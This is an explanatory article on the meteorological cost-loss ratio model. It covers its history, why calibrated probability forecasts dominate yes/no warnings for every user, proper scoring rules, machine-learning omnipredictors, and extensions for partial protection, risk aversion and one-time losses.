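# The cost-loss ratio model: separating probability forecasts from users' decisions

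## The cost-loss rule and where it came from

The cost-loss model is a simple rule for deciding when to pay for protection against a harmful event that may not happen. Meteorologists developed it during the twentieth century, mostly for frost, rain and storms, and still use it to work out what a forecast is worth. The rule uses three numbers: the probability of the event, the cost of protecting against it, and the loss that protection would prevent. A forecaster supplies the probability, while the cost and loss depend on whoever is making the decision, whom meteorologists call the user.

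Because the probability and the cost-loss ratio come from different people, the model implies a view about who should do what. The forecaster should only give an honest probability, and each user should decide whether it is high enough to act on. Wherever one group estimates a risk and another must decide what to do about it, as in flood warning and AI regulation, people disagree about whether experts can limit themselves to estimating the risk and whether the public is better off when they do.

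### The rule

Suppose an event would cause a user a loss L, which the user can avoid by paying a cost C. The user either protects or does not, and the event either happens or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | C | C |
| User does not protect | L | 0 |

In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks calls this the simplest possible decision problem, since a decision needs at least two possible actions and at least two possible outcomes. The table assumes that protection works completely, so a user who protects pays C whether or not the event occurs, while a user who does not protect loses L if it occurs and nothing otherwise.

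Let p be the probability of the event. The average bill for each course is then:

- Protect: p × C + (1 − p) × C = C
- Do not protect: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

These are expected expenses, meaning the average total of protection costs and losses that a user would bear by following the same course on many such occasions. Protecting costs C for certain. Going without costs pL on average. So the user should protect when pL is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when

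p > C/L.

Thompson (1972), one of the model's founders, gives the condition in the same form in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, but calls C/L a "critical ratio" rather than the cost-loss ratio, its usual name today. When p equals this ratio, the two courses cost the same in the long run, and Carter (1972) notes in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* that either will do.

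A user's action threshold is the probability above which that user should act, and in this simplest case it equals the cost-loss ratio. Only the ratio matters, so a household that can spend 5 to save 100 and a factory that can spend 50,000 to save a million should both act when the probability exceeds 5%. If protection costs as much as the loss it prevents, the ratio is 1 and protection is never worth buying, even when the event is certain.

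Suppose there is a 20% chance of ice on a winter night, and three users would each lose 100 if ice formed and they had not prepared for it. A hospital can salt its entrance for 5, a shop can treat its car park for 12.5, and a builder can cover and heat a freshly poured slab for 40.

| User | Cost of protecting | Cost-loss ratio | Expected expense without protection | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
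| Hospital | 5 | 5% | 20 | Protect |
| Shop | 12.5 | 12.5% | 20 | Protect |
| Builder | 40 | 40% | 20 | Do not protect |

The hospital and the shop are right to take precautions, and the builder is right not to. They have the same information and agree about the weather, but precautions cost them different amounts. Over 100 nights like this one, ice should form on about 20. Salting every night would cost the hospital 500, while never salting would cost it 2,000 in losses. To prevent the same losses, the shop would pay 1,250 and the builder 4,000. The hospital's salt will be unnecessary on about 80 of those nights, and the builder will lose a slab on about 20, but both decisions are still right given what they knew at the time.

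The rule is prescriptive, meaning that it gives the best choice for someone who wants the lowest average expense rather than describing how people actually behave. It also leaves out complications that raise or lower the threshold, such as protection that prevents only part of the loss or a user's strong aversion to large losses.

### What the forecast has to be

The sums over 100 nights assumed that ice forms on about 20 of them. A forecaster is calibrated, or "reliable" as meteorologists also say, if the event happens on about 20% of the occasions that receive a 20% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. Without calibration, the rule can lead to the wrong decision. If ice formed on only 8 of every 100 nights with a 20% forecast, the shop would spend 1,250 to avoid losses of 800.

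Calibration can be judged only over a long record of forecasts. In 1966 Edward Epstein, an American meteorologist who did much to bring formal decision theory into the field, proposed a test that forecasters could apply to themselves on any one day. As Wilks explains it, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at one third should be equally happy to take either side of a small bet at odds of two to one against rain. A forecaster who strongly prefers one side does not believe the stated probability.

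Epstein also asked how far a user should trust a forecaster with no track record. He gave the new American rain probabilities about as much initial trust as ten past forecasts would earn, which meant that a stated 50% might stand for a real chance anywhere from 20% to 80%. Suppose the forecaster then says 50% on ten days and rain falls on eight of them. The initial trust counts as ten imaginary days, five of them wet, so the user now has 13 wet days out of 20 and should read the next "50%" as 65%. As the record grows, the imaginary days matter less, and the corrected figure approaches the observed frequency of rain after such forecasts. A user who can see the record can therefore correct for a badly calibrated forecaster, but other users have to take the stated probability as given.

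A calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. If ice forms on 10% of winter nights, someone who says "10%" every evening is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing. This long-run frequency is the base rate, which meteorologists call climatology, and a sensible user relies on it when there is no forecast. With a base rate of 10%, the hospital would salt every night and neither the shop nor the builder would ever protect. Tonight's forecast of 20% changes only the shop's decision, cutting its expected expense from 20 to 12.5. The hospital gains on nights when the chance of ice drops below 5%, and the builder gains when it climbs above 40%. Wilks makes the general point that a forecast has economic value only to a user whose action it can change.

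Much of the weather information people receive comes instead as yes/no forecasts, which meteorologists call categorical or deterministic. Forecasters are seldom certain whether an event will happen, so they usually reach a yes or no by applying a cut-off to a probability. Carter points to the most natural cut-off, one half, which means announcing whichever outcome is more likely. This in effect assumes that every user has a cost-loss ratio of one half. On the 20% night, a forecaster using this cut-off announces "no ice", and the hospital and the shop, if they believe it, leave the ground unsalted. A more cautious forecaster might say "ice" at anything above 10%, and then the builder who follows the forecast spends 40 to avoid an expected loss of 20. Either forecast leads some users to the wrong decision, and the same problem arises whenever yes/no forecasts are imperfect and users' cost-loss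 ratios differ enough.

### From yes/no warnings to probabilities

Probability forecasting and cost-loss calculations began separately. Meteorologists long regarded W. E. Cooke's 1906 work as the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, until *The early history of probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) traced parts of the reasoning further back. Wilks thinks that Hallenbeck's 1920 paper on rain may have been the first to attach a numerical probability to a clearly defined future event, as modern probability forecasts do.

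Work on the cost-loss side began two years later, without probability forecasts. In 1922 Anders Ångström in Sweden and E. G. Bilham in Britain each worked out when it pays to act on a warning that says only yes or no. Bilham's example was a road builder who could pay men to spread sacking over new concrete in case of frost. Bilham compared three policies: protecting only when the forecast was yes, protecting always, and never protecting. With precautions at £1, possible damage of £10, and an event that came one time in four, 100 occasions cost £250 without protection and £100 with constant protection. Following the forecast cost £50 if the forecaster caught nine events in ten and predicted the event no more often than it occurred.

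Bilham found that following the forecast beats never protecting when the chance of a correct forecast exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the possible damage. This is the cost-loss rule, though not under that name, applied to days when the forecast is yes. The condition for beating constant protection can be rearranged into the same rule for days when the forecast is no, which requires the chance of the event to be smaller than the ratio. But Bilham's probability described the forecaster's overall record, so it did not vary with how uncertain a particular night's forecast was.

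The two lines of work were combined in 1950, when J. C. Thompson set out the cost-loss problem in what became its standard form. He presented it as a consequence of what he called "the principle of calculated risk", and one of his motivating examples was pouring concrete when it might rain. Irving Gringorten published an equivalent model the same year. In 1952 Thompson showed that any imperfect yes/no forecast leaves some users worse off than if they had relied on the base rate alone. In 1955 he and the statistician Glenn Brier published the formal derivation that later writers cite.

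The economists Nelson and Winter (1960) concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable, with no gain in forecasting skill, by presenting their conclusions in a better form. From 1966, Allan Murphy, Epstein's doctoral student, regularly used the cost-loss problem to compare kinds of forecast and the scores forecasters use to judge them.

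Forecasting practice lagged behind the theory. The US Weather Bureau and a private company, the Travelers Weather Service, both began experimenting with rain probabilities in the mid-1950s, and the Bureau made them an official product nationwide in 1965. The percentage was the probability of at least a hundredth of an inch of rain, or the equivalent in snow, at a particular place during the forecast period. Even so, some people, including forecasters, thought it meant the share of an area that would get wet. Epstein wrote in 1966 that probabilities would have come into wide use much sooner if the public, and especially the meteorologists who had to issue them, had not had doubts about how to use and interpret them.

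Thompson noted in 1972 that the national weather service still gave probabilities only for rain and snow, and only at a limited number of places. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, likewise described public forecasts of everything except rain as categorical. From losses reported by American farms and businesses, Thompson estimated that better forecasting could save the country $739 million a year, including $322 million from telling users how uncertain existing forecasts were. These figures are rough because many of the reported losses were guesses.

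### Who first separated the roles

Bilham had seen little harm in letting the user's interests influence a forecast. He expected that a forecaster who knew the purpose was to avoid damage would lean towards forecasting yes, and he thought a moderate lean would usually save money. That is plausible when protection is cheap, but it is bad advice for users whose protection is expensive, because they pay for it at every false alarm.

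Gringorten took the opposite view in a 1950 paper, and he seems to have been the first to draw the lesson from the cost-loss model itself. According to Wilks, he used the model to illustrate why the forecaster and the decision maker should have separate roles, and to argue that probability forecasts make the separation possible. Someone might accept either claim without the other, agreeing that forecasters should not choose a user's precautions but thinking that in practice they have to say something more definite than a number, or agreeing that they could stop at the number but thinking that this would serve people badly.

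Epstein gave the idea its best-known phrase in 1962, when he wrote that meteorology involves a "duality of roles". The meteorologist studies the weather and estimates its future state, and the entrepreneur or other user must be able to evaluate the estimate and choose the most favourable course of action. On this view, a forecaster who gives only a yes/no forecast does part of the user's job without knowing the user's circumstances. Wilks, who studied under Epstein's student Murphy, says that such a forecaster usurps the decision maker's role.

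Epstein's version is demanding for users, who must know a cost and a loss and be able to reason with a probability. He also did not completely separate the forecaster's role from the user's. At the end of the same 1962 paper, he asked whether the best forecasting procedure might be the one that discriminates most sharply between the consequences of users' decisions, rather than between types of weather. A forecaster who leaves the decision to the user may still need to know which decisions users face, if only to choose which event to give a probability for.

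## Why one calibrated probability can serve every user

Once forecaster and user have agreed on which event matters, such as ice on a particular road tonight, the case for separating their roles is that the user can turn a probability into a yes/no forecast at any cut-off but cannot recover the probability from a forecast of "no ice". If the forecaster's cut-off is 50%, "no ice" could mean a 2% chance or a 45% chance. The builder with the fresh slab, who should protect it when the chance is above 40%, needs to know which.

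### The dominance argument

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. A calibrated probability dominates a yes/no forecast. Because the probability is calibrated, ice forms on a fraction f of the nights when the forecaster states a probability f. Over those nights, a user pays C a night by protecting, or an average of fL a night by not protecting. A user who follows the cost-loss rule pays the smaller of the two.

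Suppose the same user instead follows a yes/no forecast based on the same probabilities, protects every night, never protects, or tosses a coin. On nights when the forecast probability is f, each method costs an average of C, fL, or something in between, so never less than the smaller of the two. This holds for every value of f, and therefore for all the nights together. Whatever C and L are, a user who applies the rule to the calibrated probability does at least as well as one who relies on the yes/no forecast or the base rate.

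In *The Value of Climatological, Categorical, and Probabilistic Forecasts in the Cost-Loss Ratio Situation* (1977), Murphy derived the expense of using the base rate, yes/no forecasts, probabilities and perfect forecasts, and showed that completely calibrated probabilities are worth more than the base rate or yes/no forecasts at every cost-loss ratio. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, this is no longer guaranteed, and some users may do better with the base rate or a yes/no forecast. But in the hypothetical and real sets of forecasts Murphy examined, even moderately miscalibrated probabilities were worth more at most, if not all, ratios. This is an observation about those sets, not a theorem, and Wilks adds that it does not hold when the forecasts are very poor.

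*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) gives a general rule for users who can see the forecaster's record and correct for miscalibration. They should act on a stated probability if the event has followed it with a frequency above their cost-loss ratio. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, points to a simpler remedy, in which the forecaster relabels the probabilities to match the record before issuing them. The relabelling depends only on past forecasts and outcomes, so the forecaster can do it once for everyone without knowing any user's costs.

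The proof compares a calibrated probability with a yes/no forecast based on the same information, so it doesn't show which forecaster a user should trust. A yes/no forecast from someone with better information can be more useful than a calibrated probability from someone with worse information, and no forecast is more useful than a perfect yes/no forecast.

A user who acts whenever the probability exceeds their cost-loss ratio turns it into a yes/no forecast with the right cut-off for their decision. This answers a common complaint, reported by Richardson, who worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, that probabilities have no place in the real world because users have to make yes/no decisions.

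A forecaster who replaces "yes" or "no" with a single quantity, such as millimetres of rain, still chooses a cut-off for users. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that a user with a ratio of 10% who wants to protect against any rain should look at the amount that rainfall has a 90% chance of staying below, and act if that amount is above zero. This is equivalent to acting when the probability of rain exceeds 10%. A user with a ratio of 50% needs a different amount, the one that rainfall is as likely to exceed as not, so a forecaster who publishes only one of these amounts is choosing a ratio for everyone.

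### A worked example

Wilks gives a made-up record of calibrated forecasts in which the forecaster uses only eleven probabilities.

| Stated probability of bad weather | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 29% | 16% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6.5% | 6% | 5.5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |

Because the forecasts are calibrated, the average of the stated probabilities, weighted by how often the forecaster uses each one, equals the base rate of 30%. Suppose three users would each lose 100 on an unprotected bad day, and protection costs them 5, 50 and 70 a day, respectively. The next table gives each user's expected expense per day. The yes/no forecasts come from the same forecaster, who announces bad weather whenever the probability reaches 50% in one version and 30% in the other.

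| Cost-loss ratio | Base rate alone | Probabilities | Yes/no at 50% | Yes/no at 30% | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.00 | 3.55 | 10.30 | 5.85 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 30.00 | 23.80 | 23.80 | 26.10 | 15.00 |
| 70% | 30.00 | 27.90 | 29.80 | 35.10 | 21.00 |

Knowing only the base rate, the 5% user protects every day and pays 5 a day. The probabilities let that user skip protection on the 29% of days with no chance of bad weather, which cuts the average to 3.55 without incurring any losses. With yes/no forecasts that use a 50% threshold, the user protects on the 30% of days when the forecaster announces bad weather, at an average cost of 1.50 a day. But bad weather also follows a "no" forecast on 8.8 of every 100 days, and each of those days costs 100. The average total is 10.30 a day, more than twice what the user would pay by ignoring the forecasts and protecting every day.

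The 50% user pays the same with probabilities as with yes/no forecasts at 50%, because this user would have chosen that cut-off. The 70% user saves 2.10 a day with probabilities but only 0.20 with yes/no forecasts at 50%. The forecaster knows the same amount in each case, so these differences come entirely from the form of the forecast. Nelson and Winter had this kind of gain in mind in 1960.

Meteorologists often compare users by relative economic value, the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast, both measured against using the base rate alone. A perfect forecast would save the 5% user 3.50 a day and the probabilities save 1.45, so the probabilities have a relative economic value of 41% for that user. Their value is also 41% for the 50% user, and 23% for the 70% user. The yes/no forecasts with a 50% threshold are worth −151%, 41% and 2% to the same three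 users. The absolute saving from the probabilities is greatest for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, 30% here, because without a forecast that user has no reason to prefer protecting to not protecting.

### Who loses from a yes/no forecast

Thompson found in 1952 that every imperfect yes/no forecast leaves some users worse off than the base rate would. A user who follows the forecast goes unprotected on "no" days, which saves money compared with always protecting only if the chance of the event on those days is below the user's cost-loss ratio. The user protects on "yes" days, which saves money compared with never protecting only if the chance of the event on those days is above the ratio. So the forecast is worth following only for users whose ratios lie between these two chances.

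In the worked example, a forecaster uses a 50% cut-off, and bad weather arrives on 12.6% of the days with a "no" forecast and 70.7% of the days with a "yes". Users with a cost-loss ratio below 12.6% or above 70.7% would do better to ignore these forecasts. The forecasts would help all users only if they were perfect, with bad weather always following a "yes" and never following a "no".

Thompson's result matters in practice because some users' ratios appear to fall outside the range. Richardson lists some estimates of real ratios, including about 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter, all below 12.6%. A different base rate or a more skilful forecaster would move the boundaries, but a cut-off at "more likely than not" seems likely to fail many people for whom protection is cheap relative to their potential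 loss.

The forecaster can lower the warning threshold, the single probability at which the forecaster warns everyone. With a threshold of 30%, the forecasts in the example are worth following for users with cost-loss ratios between 6.5% and 58.7%. At 10%, bad weather never follows a "no", so no user's ratio is too low for the forecasts to be worth following. But the forecaster says "yes" on 71% of days, and users with ratios above 42% are better off ignoring the warnings. Lowering the threshold shifts costs from users with low ratios to users with high ones.

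A forecaster with a single client could ask for the client's cost-loss ratio, use it as the threshold, and lose nothing by saying only yes or no. But forecasters rarely have only one client or a group of clients with the same ratio, so Wilks regards any threshold as somewhat arbitrary and the yes/no forecaster as usurping the user's role.

### The Brier score as an average over users

The value of a forecast differs for each user, but a weather service also wants an overall measure of how good its forecasts are. The usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of ice scores 0.64 if ice forms and 0.04 if it does not.

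The formula measures users' costs and losses, although neither appears in it. If L = 1, the cost of protection equals the user's cost-loss ratio, c. The forecaster states p, and each user protects if c is below p. We can then compare what each user pays with what the same user would have paid with perfect foresight, which is c if the event happens and nothing if it does not.

- If the event happens, users with c below p have protected and pay c, so they have no excess expense. Users with c above p have not protected and pay 1 instead of c, an excess of 1 − c. Averaged over all ratios from 0 to 1, the excess is the integral of (1 − c) from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2.
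- If the event does not happen, users with c below p have paid c for nothing, and the others have paid nothing. The average excess is the integral of c from 0 to p, which is p²/2.

When users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average excess expense is half the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Richardson traces this link to a 1966 paper by Murphy and expresses it using the Brier skill score, the proportion by which forecasts improve on the Brier score of the base rate. If these users also have the same potential loss, the skill score equals the saving from the forecasts as a share of the saving from perfect ones.

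In Wilks's example, the forecaster's probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.119, against 0.21 for forecasting the base rate of 30% every day, which gives a skill score of 43%. If the potential loss is 100 and users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, users would pay on average 5.9 a day more with the probabilities than with perfect foresight. They would pay 8.8 more with yes/no forecasts that use a 50% threshold, and 10.5 more with only the base rate.

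Even spacing is a strong assumption, since the few known ratios are nearly all low. If users' ratios range evenly from 0 to only 20%, the average excess is 3.7 with probabilities, 7.0 with the base rate and 8.8 with the yes/no forecasts, so these users would have done better on average with the base rate than with the yes/no forecasts. The probabilities have the lowest average excess under either assumption, as they must by the dominance argument, but the order of the other two reverses.

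The assumed distribution of users' cost-loss ratios can affect what a weather service decides to build. Forecasters often get their probabilities from an ensemble: they run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce the event. In an idealised calculation, Richardson found that going beyond 30 to 50 runs adds little to the Brier skill score. But when users were concentrated at low ratios and the event had a base rate of 1%, ensembles of several hundred runs gave more benefit. The choice between the two scores therefore partly determines which users the extra computing will help.

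### Rewarding honesty without knowing the users

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and the cost-loss model shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of ice is 20% but states 30%. Users with cost-loss ratios between 20% and 30% will now protect, although the forecaster should expect this to cost them more than it saves. Other users' decisions don't change. The exaggeration therefore raises the average expense the forecaster should expect across users, which worsens the expected score. Understating the chance also raises the expected expense, because users whose ratios lie between the stated figure and 20% will fail to protect when they should.

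Nothing in this reasoning requires users to be evenly spread. In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), the statistician Mark Schervish showed that it works for any spread. Give each ratio c a weight w(c), which can be zero but not negative, and put the weight into the integrals that produced the Brier score:

- if the event happens, the score is the integral of (1 − c) × w(c) from p to 1;
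- if it does not, the score is the integral of c × w(c) from 0 to p.

Every choice of weights gives a proper scoring rule, and every proper scoring rule for a yes/no event, with some technical exceptions, comes from some choice of weights. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) interprets w(c) as the probability that someone faces a decision with threshold c, multiplied by the stakes of that decision.

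Levinstein begins with a single decision, whether Alice should carry an umbrella. She loses 2 by carrying it on a dry day and saves 3 by having it on a wet one, so she should take it if the chance of rain exceeds 2/5. If only this decision counts, forecasts of 10% and 30% get the same score, since Alice leaves the umbrella at home either way. A forecaster who believes 30% therefore neither gains nor loses by saying 10%. Reporting the believed probability becomes the only best choice when the score gives some weight to thresholds throughout the range from 0 to 1, because then any other report leads some possible user to a worse decision.

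Weighting all cost-loss ratios c equally gives the Brier score. Weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grow very large near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score, where the forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The logarithmic score suits decisions about rare disasters, though not perfectly. Levinstein says that a homeowner buying insurance cares a great deal whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 0.01%, but hardly at all whether it is one in a million or one in ten million. For everyday decisions about rain, Levinstein would put most of the weight near 50%.

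An employer who wants honest probabilities can pay a forecaster by score without knowing who will use the forecasts. Any weighting of cost-loss ratios will work if it leaves no gaps and the forecaster cares about the expected score. But the weights matter when the employer has to choose between two forecasters. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) note in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that real forecasters seldom make ideal use of what they know, and that one may do better than another under the Brier score but worse under a different proper score.

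Ehm and colleagues plot each forecaster's average excess expense against the cost-loss ratio, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the user's cost-loss ratio. In Wilks's example, the curve for the base rate crosses the curve for yes/no forecasts with a 50% threshold at ratios of 12.6% and 70.7%. The curves cannot cross when both forecasters make ideal use of their information and one knows everything the other knows and more. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that the better informed forecaster is then preferable for every user.

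Winkler, who ran forecasting experiments with Murphy, also found that a payoff that keeps a forecaster honest does not in general suit the person evaluating the forecaster. The logarithmic payoff is the only exception. Suppose that on two days Anna gave probabilities of 90% and 5% to what actually happened, and Ben gave 25% and 20%. Ben gave the pair of outcomes a slightly higher probability, 5% against 4.5%, so someone asking whose probabilities the outcomes support should lean very slightly towards Ben. But Anna has the better Brier score. The logarithmic score favours Ben, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

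### Predictions for decisions nobody has specified

A forecaster's record can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated for a particular user. Suppose a forecaster gives a city a 20% chance of ice every night, and ice forms on 30% of nights in the valley and 10% on the hill. If the record covers equal numbers of nights in each place, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A shop on the hill with a ratio of 12.5% salts every night, spending 12.5 to avoid an average loss of 10. A shop in the valley with a ratio of 25% never salts, and loses an average of 30 a night when salting would cost 25. The dominance proof requires that the event occur on a fraction f of the user's own nights with a forecast of f, and neither shop's nights meet that condition.

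Computer scientists have run into the same problem with machine-learning models that estimate probabilities for individual cases. They usually choose a loss function, which assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome, and train a model to minimise it. A single user's table of costs and losses is one such function. Because different users have different loss functions, each would seem to need a separate model.

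In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan and colleagues proposed training one model for users with different loss functions. An omnipredictor outputs a probability, which each user converts into an action by a simple calculation for their own loss function, without going back to the data. Comparing the probability with C/L is one such calculation. An omnipredictor is defined for a particular family of loss functions and class of competing decision rules. For every loss function in the family, the resulting actions must do almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss function.

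The true probability for each case would meet this standard for any loss function and any class of rules. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains this with reasoning close to the dominance argument. For a given true probability, each loss function has a best action, and taking that action in every case gives the best average over all cases. In general, nobody can learn the true probabilities from a limited amount of data and computing. But Gopalan and colleagues showed that a model can be an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions with bounded slope without matching the true probabilities. This requires, roughly, that an algorithm can find a competing rule that beats guessing whenever a good one exists.

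A cost-loss user belongs to this family. If the user can protect any fraction t of the property, the total cost is Ct when the event does not happen and Ct + (1 − t)L when it does. Both expressions are linear in t, and therefore convex.

The method of Gopalan and colleagues relies on multicalibration, which requires a model's probabilities to match the observed frequencies within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. In the city with the hill, a multicalibrated model whose groups included the two neighbourhoods would have to replace the flat 20% with 10% on the hill and 30% in the valley. The shop on the hill would then stop salting and the shop in the valley would start. The method guarantees only that results will be about as good as those of the best competing rule, so they could still be poor if all the competing rules are poor.

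Later work has widened the range of users. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2022) covers decisions under constraints, where a user cannot decide each case separately. A council with enough salt for ten roads has to compare roads with one another, so a threshold of C/L is no longer enough. The council also needs to know how the cases are distributed, which it can learn from data without recorded outcomes. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the idea from yes/no events to quantities. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) addresses how much data is required, since the known bounds had improved little after the first results.

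Users may also need less than full calibration. Decision calibration, which Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, requires only that a model's probabilities correctly predict, on average, the losses a given set of users will incur by acting on them. For one cost-loss user, the average stated probability must match the frequency of the event separately on the nights when the user protects and on the nights when the user does not. If both conditions hold, the user is guaranteed to do at least as well by following the forecasts as by always or never protecting.

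A user may still be able to do better even when the forecasts pass this check. Suppose the shop with a ratio of 12.5% salts on equal numbers of nights with forecasts of 20% and 40%, and ice forms on 8% and 52% of them, respectively. The average forecast and the frequency of ice are both 30%, so the forecasts pass, but the shop would save an average of 4.5 on each night with a 20% forecast by not salting.

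*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) looks for a way to relabel a model's probabilities so that no other relabelling of a given kind would serve any user better. If the relabelling must preserve the order of the original probabilities, Pool Adjacent Violators, a method from 1955, already achieves this. It starts from the frequency observed after each stated probability and merges neighbouring values whose frequencies are out of order. Suppose ice formed on 12 of the 100 nights when a forecaster said 10%, 18 of the 100 when they said 20%, and 14 of the 100 when they said 30%. The frequency is lower after 30% than after 20%, so the method pools those 200 nights, on which ice formed 32 times. A forecast of 10% becomes 12%, and forecasts of 20% and 30% both become 16%.

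A weather service could relabel its forecasts using its own archive and then leave each user to compare the new probability with C/L. On the record used for the relabelling, no other order-preserving correction would have saved any user more money. But the shops on the hill and in the valley would gain nothing, because relabelling changes only the number attached to a forecast. Two neighbourhoods that received the same forecast before would still receive the same one.

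## Decisions the simple rule does not fit

The shops on the hill and in the valley face the simplest decision the model allows. Salt works completely, only the average expense matters, tonight's choice has no effect on tomorrow's, and salting a doorstep does not change the weather. Each of these assumptions fails for some real decisions. Sometimes this only changes the probability at which a user should act, and the forecaster can still state a probability without knowing anything about the users. In other cases the forecaster has to consider what users will do.

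### Protection that works only in part

Orchard heaters cost money to hire, burn more fuel on a frosty night than on a mild one, and still let some fruit freeze. Richardson handles such cases by giving each of the four combinations of action and weather its own expense.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| User acts | A₁ | A₀ |
| User does not act | N₁ | N₀ |

Acting costs pA₁ + (1 − p)A₀ on average, and not acting costs pN₁ + (1 − p)N₀. Acting is cheaper when

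p > (A₀ − N₀) / [(A₀ − N₀) + (N₁ − A₁)].

The term A₀ − N₀ is what the user wastes by acting when the event does not happen, and N₁ − A₁ is what the user saves by acting when it does. In the simplest case these are C and L − C, so the threshold is again C/L. Suppose a grower without heaters would lose a crop worth 100 to frost. Heaters cost 5 to hire and another 10 in fuel if frost comes, and even with them the frost destroys 20 worth of fruit. The grower wastes 5 on a mild night and saves 65 on a frosty one, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 65), or about 7%.

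When the cost of acting is the same in either case, the formula has a short form. Let s be the share of the loss that protection prevents. Acting then costs C plus p(1 − s)L on average, while not acting costs pL, so the user should act when

p × s × L > C.

If the builder's cover and heating save only 80% of the value of a slab, the threshold rises from 40% to 50%. If they save less than 40%, they are not worth the expense even when ice is certain.

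The forecaster does not need to know any of this. Richardson shows that the formula for relative economic value stays the same when the new ratio replaces C/L, so the earlier comparison of probabilities with yes/no forecasts still holds. The user has the harder job of listing everything at stake, including any losses to other people.

### Aversion to large losses

Minimising average expense suits someone who faces the same gamble hundreds of times or can easily bear the loss. A builder who would go bankrupt over one ruined slab may sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid it. Economists describe such preferences with utility, a number for how good an outcome is to a particular person. Wilks gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $1,000 to a coin toss for $2,000. For that person, $1,000 has more than half the utility of $2,000.

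Richardson sets the utility of the best outcome, no expense at all, to 1 and that of the worst, losing L, to 0. The utility of paying C for certain, U, lies somewhere between. Going without protection gives an average utility of 1 − p, so protection is better when U > 1 − p, or

p > 1 − U.

For someone who cares only about average expense, U is 1 − C/L and the threshold is C/L. A risk-averse user minds the certain payment less relative to the full loss, so U is higher and the threshold is lower.

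Suppose the builder's utility is the logarithm of remaining wealth, a common assumption under which each halving of wealth lowers utility by the same amount. A builder with savings of 110 would have 70 left after paying for protection and only 10 after losing the slab. This builder should cover the slab when the chance of ice exceeds log(110/70) divided by log(110/10), which is about 19%. A 20% chance of ice is therefore enough to justify protection for this builder, but not for one with savings of 10,000, whose threshold is just under 40%.

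Users can find their thresholds by judging what chance of the worst outcome would make them indifferent between risking it and paying for protection. They do not need to know their utility function or put a price on the consequences. Richardson thinks that most users are probably averse to risk.

Some meteorologists count this against the model. Persson, in *We cannot escape probabilities*, notes that the cost-loss rule favours an 80% chance of €1,000 over a certain €700, whereas most people would take the €700. Persson prefers prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose. The objection is a reason to doubt that C/L describes people's actual thresholds, but people can still be left to set their own. Prospect theory also holds that people often gamble to escape a certain loss, which would make them protect less readily. A forecaster who tried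 to adjust for risk attitudes would therefore not know whether to raise or lower the probability.

### A loss that can happen only once

Frost that kills a crop on Monday leaves nothing to protect on Tuesday. Suppose a grower faces two nights of possible frost, with independent probabilities p₁ and p₂, and can lose the crop only once. Working backwards from the second night gives the answer. If the crop is still alive, the grower faces the ordinary one-night choice and pays the smaller of C and p₂L. Call this best expected expense m. On the first night the choices are:

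- Protect: pay C now and m tomorrow, a total of C + m.
- Do not protect: lose L with probability p₁, and otherwise pay m tomorrow, a total of p₁L + (1 − p₁)m.

Protecting is cheaper when C is less than p₁(L − m), or

p₁ > C/(L − m).

When frost threatens on two nights, a crop that survives the first night is worth only L − m to the grower, where m is the expected cost of the second night. Suppose that L = 100, C = 10 and the chance of frost is 10.5% on both nights. The grower should protect the crop on the second night, because 10.5% is above C/L = 10%, so m is 10. The threshold on the first night is then C/(L − m) = 10/90, or 11.1%, so the grower should leave the crop unprotected that night, although the forecast is the same.

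| Plan | Expected expense |
|---|---|
| Protect both nights | 20.00 |
| Protect the first night only | 20.50 |
| Protect the second night only | 19.45 |
| Never protect | 19.90 |

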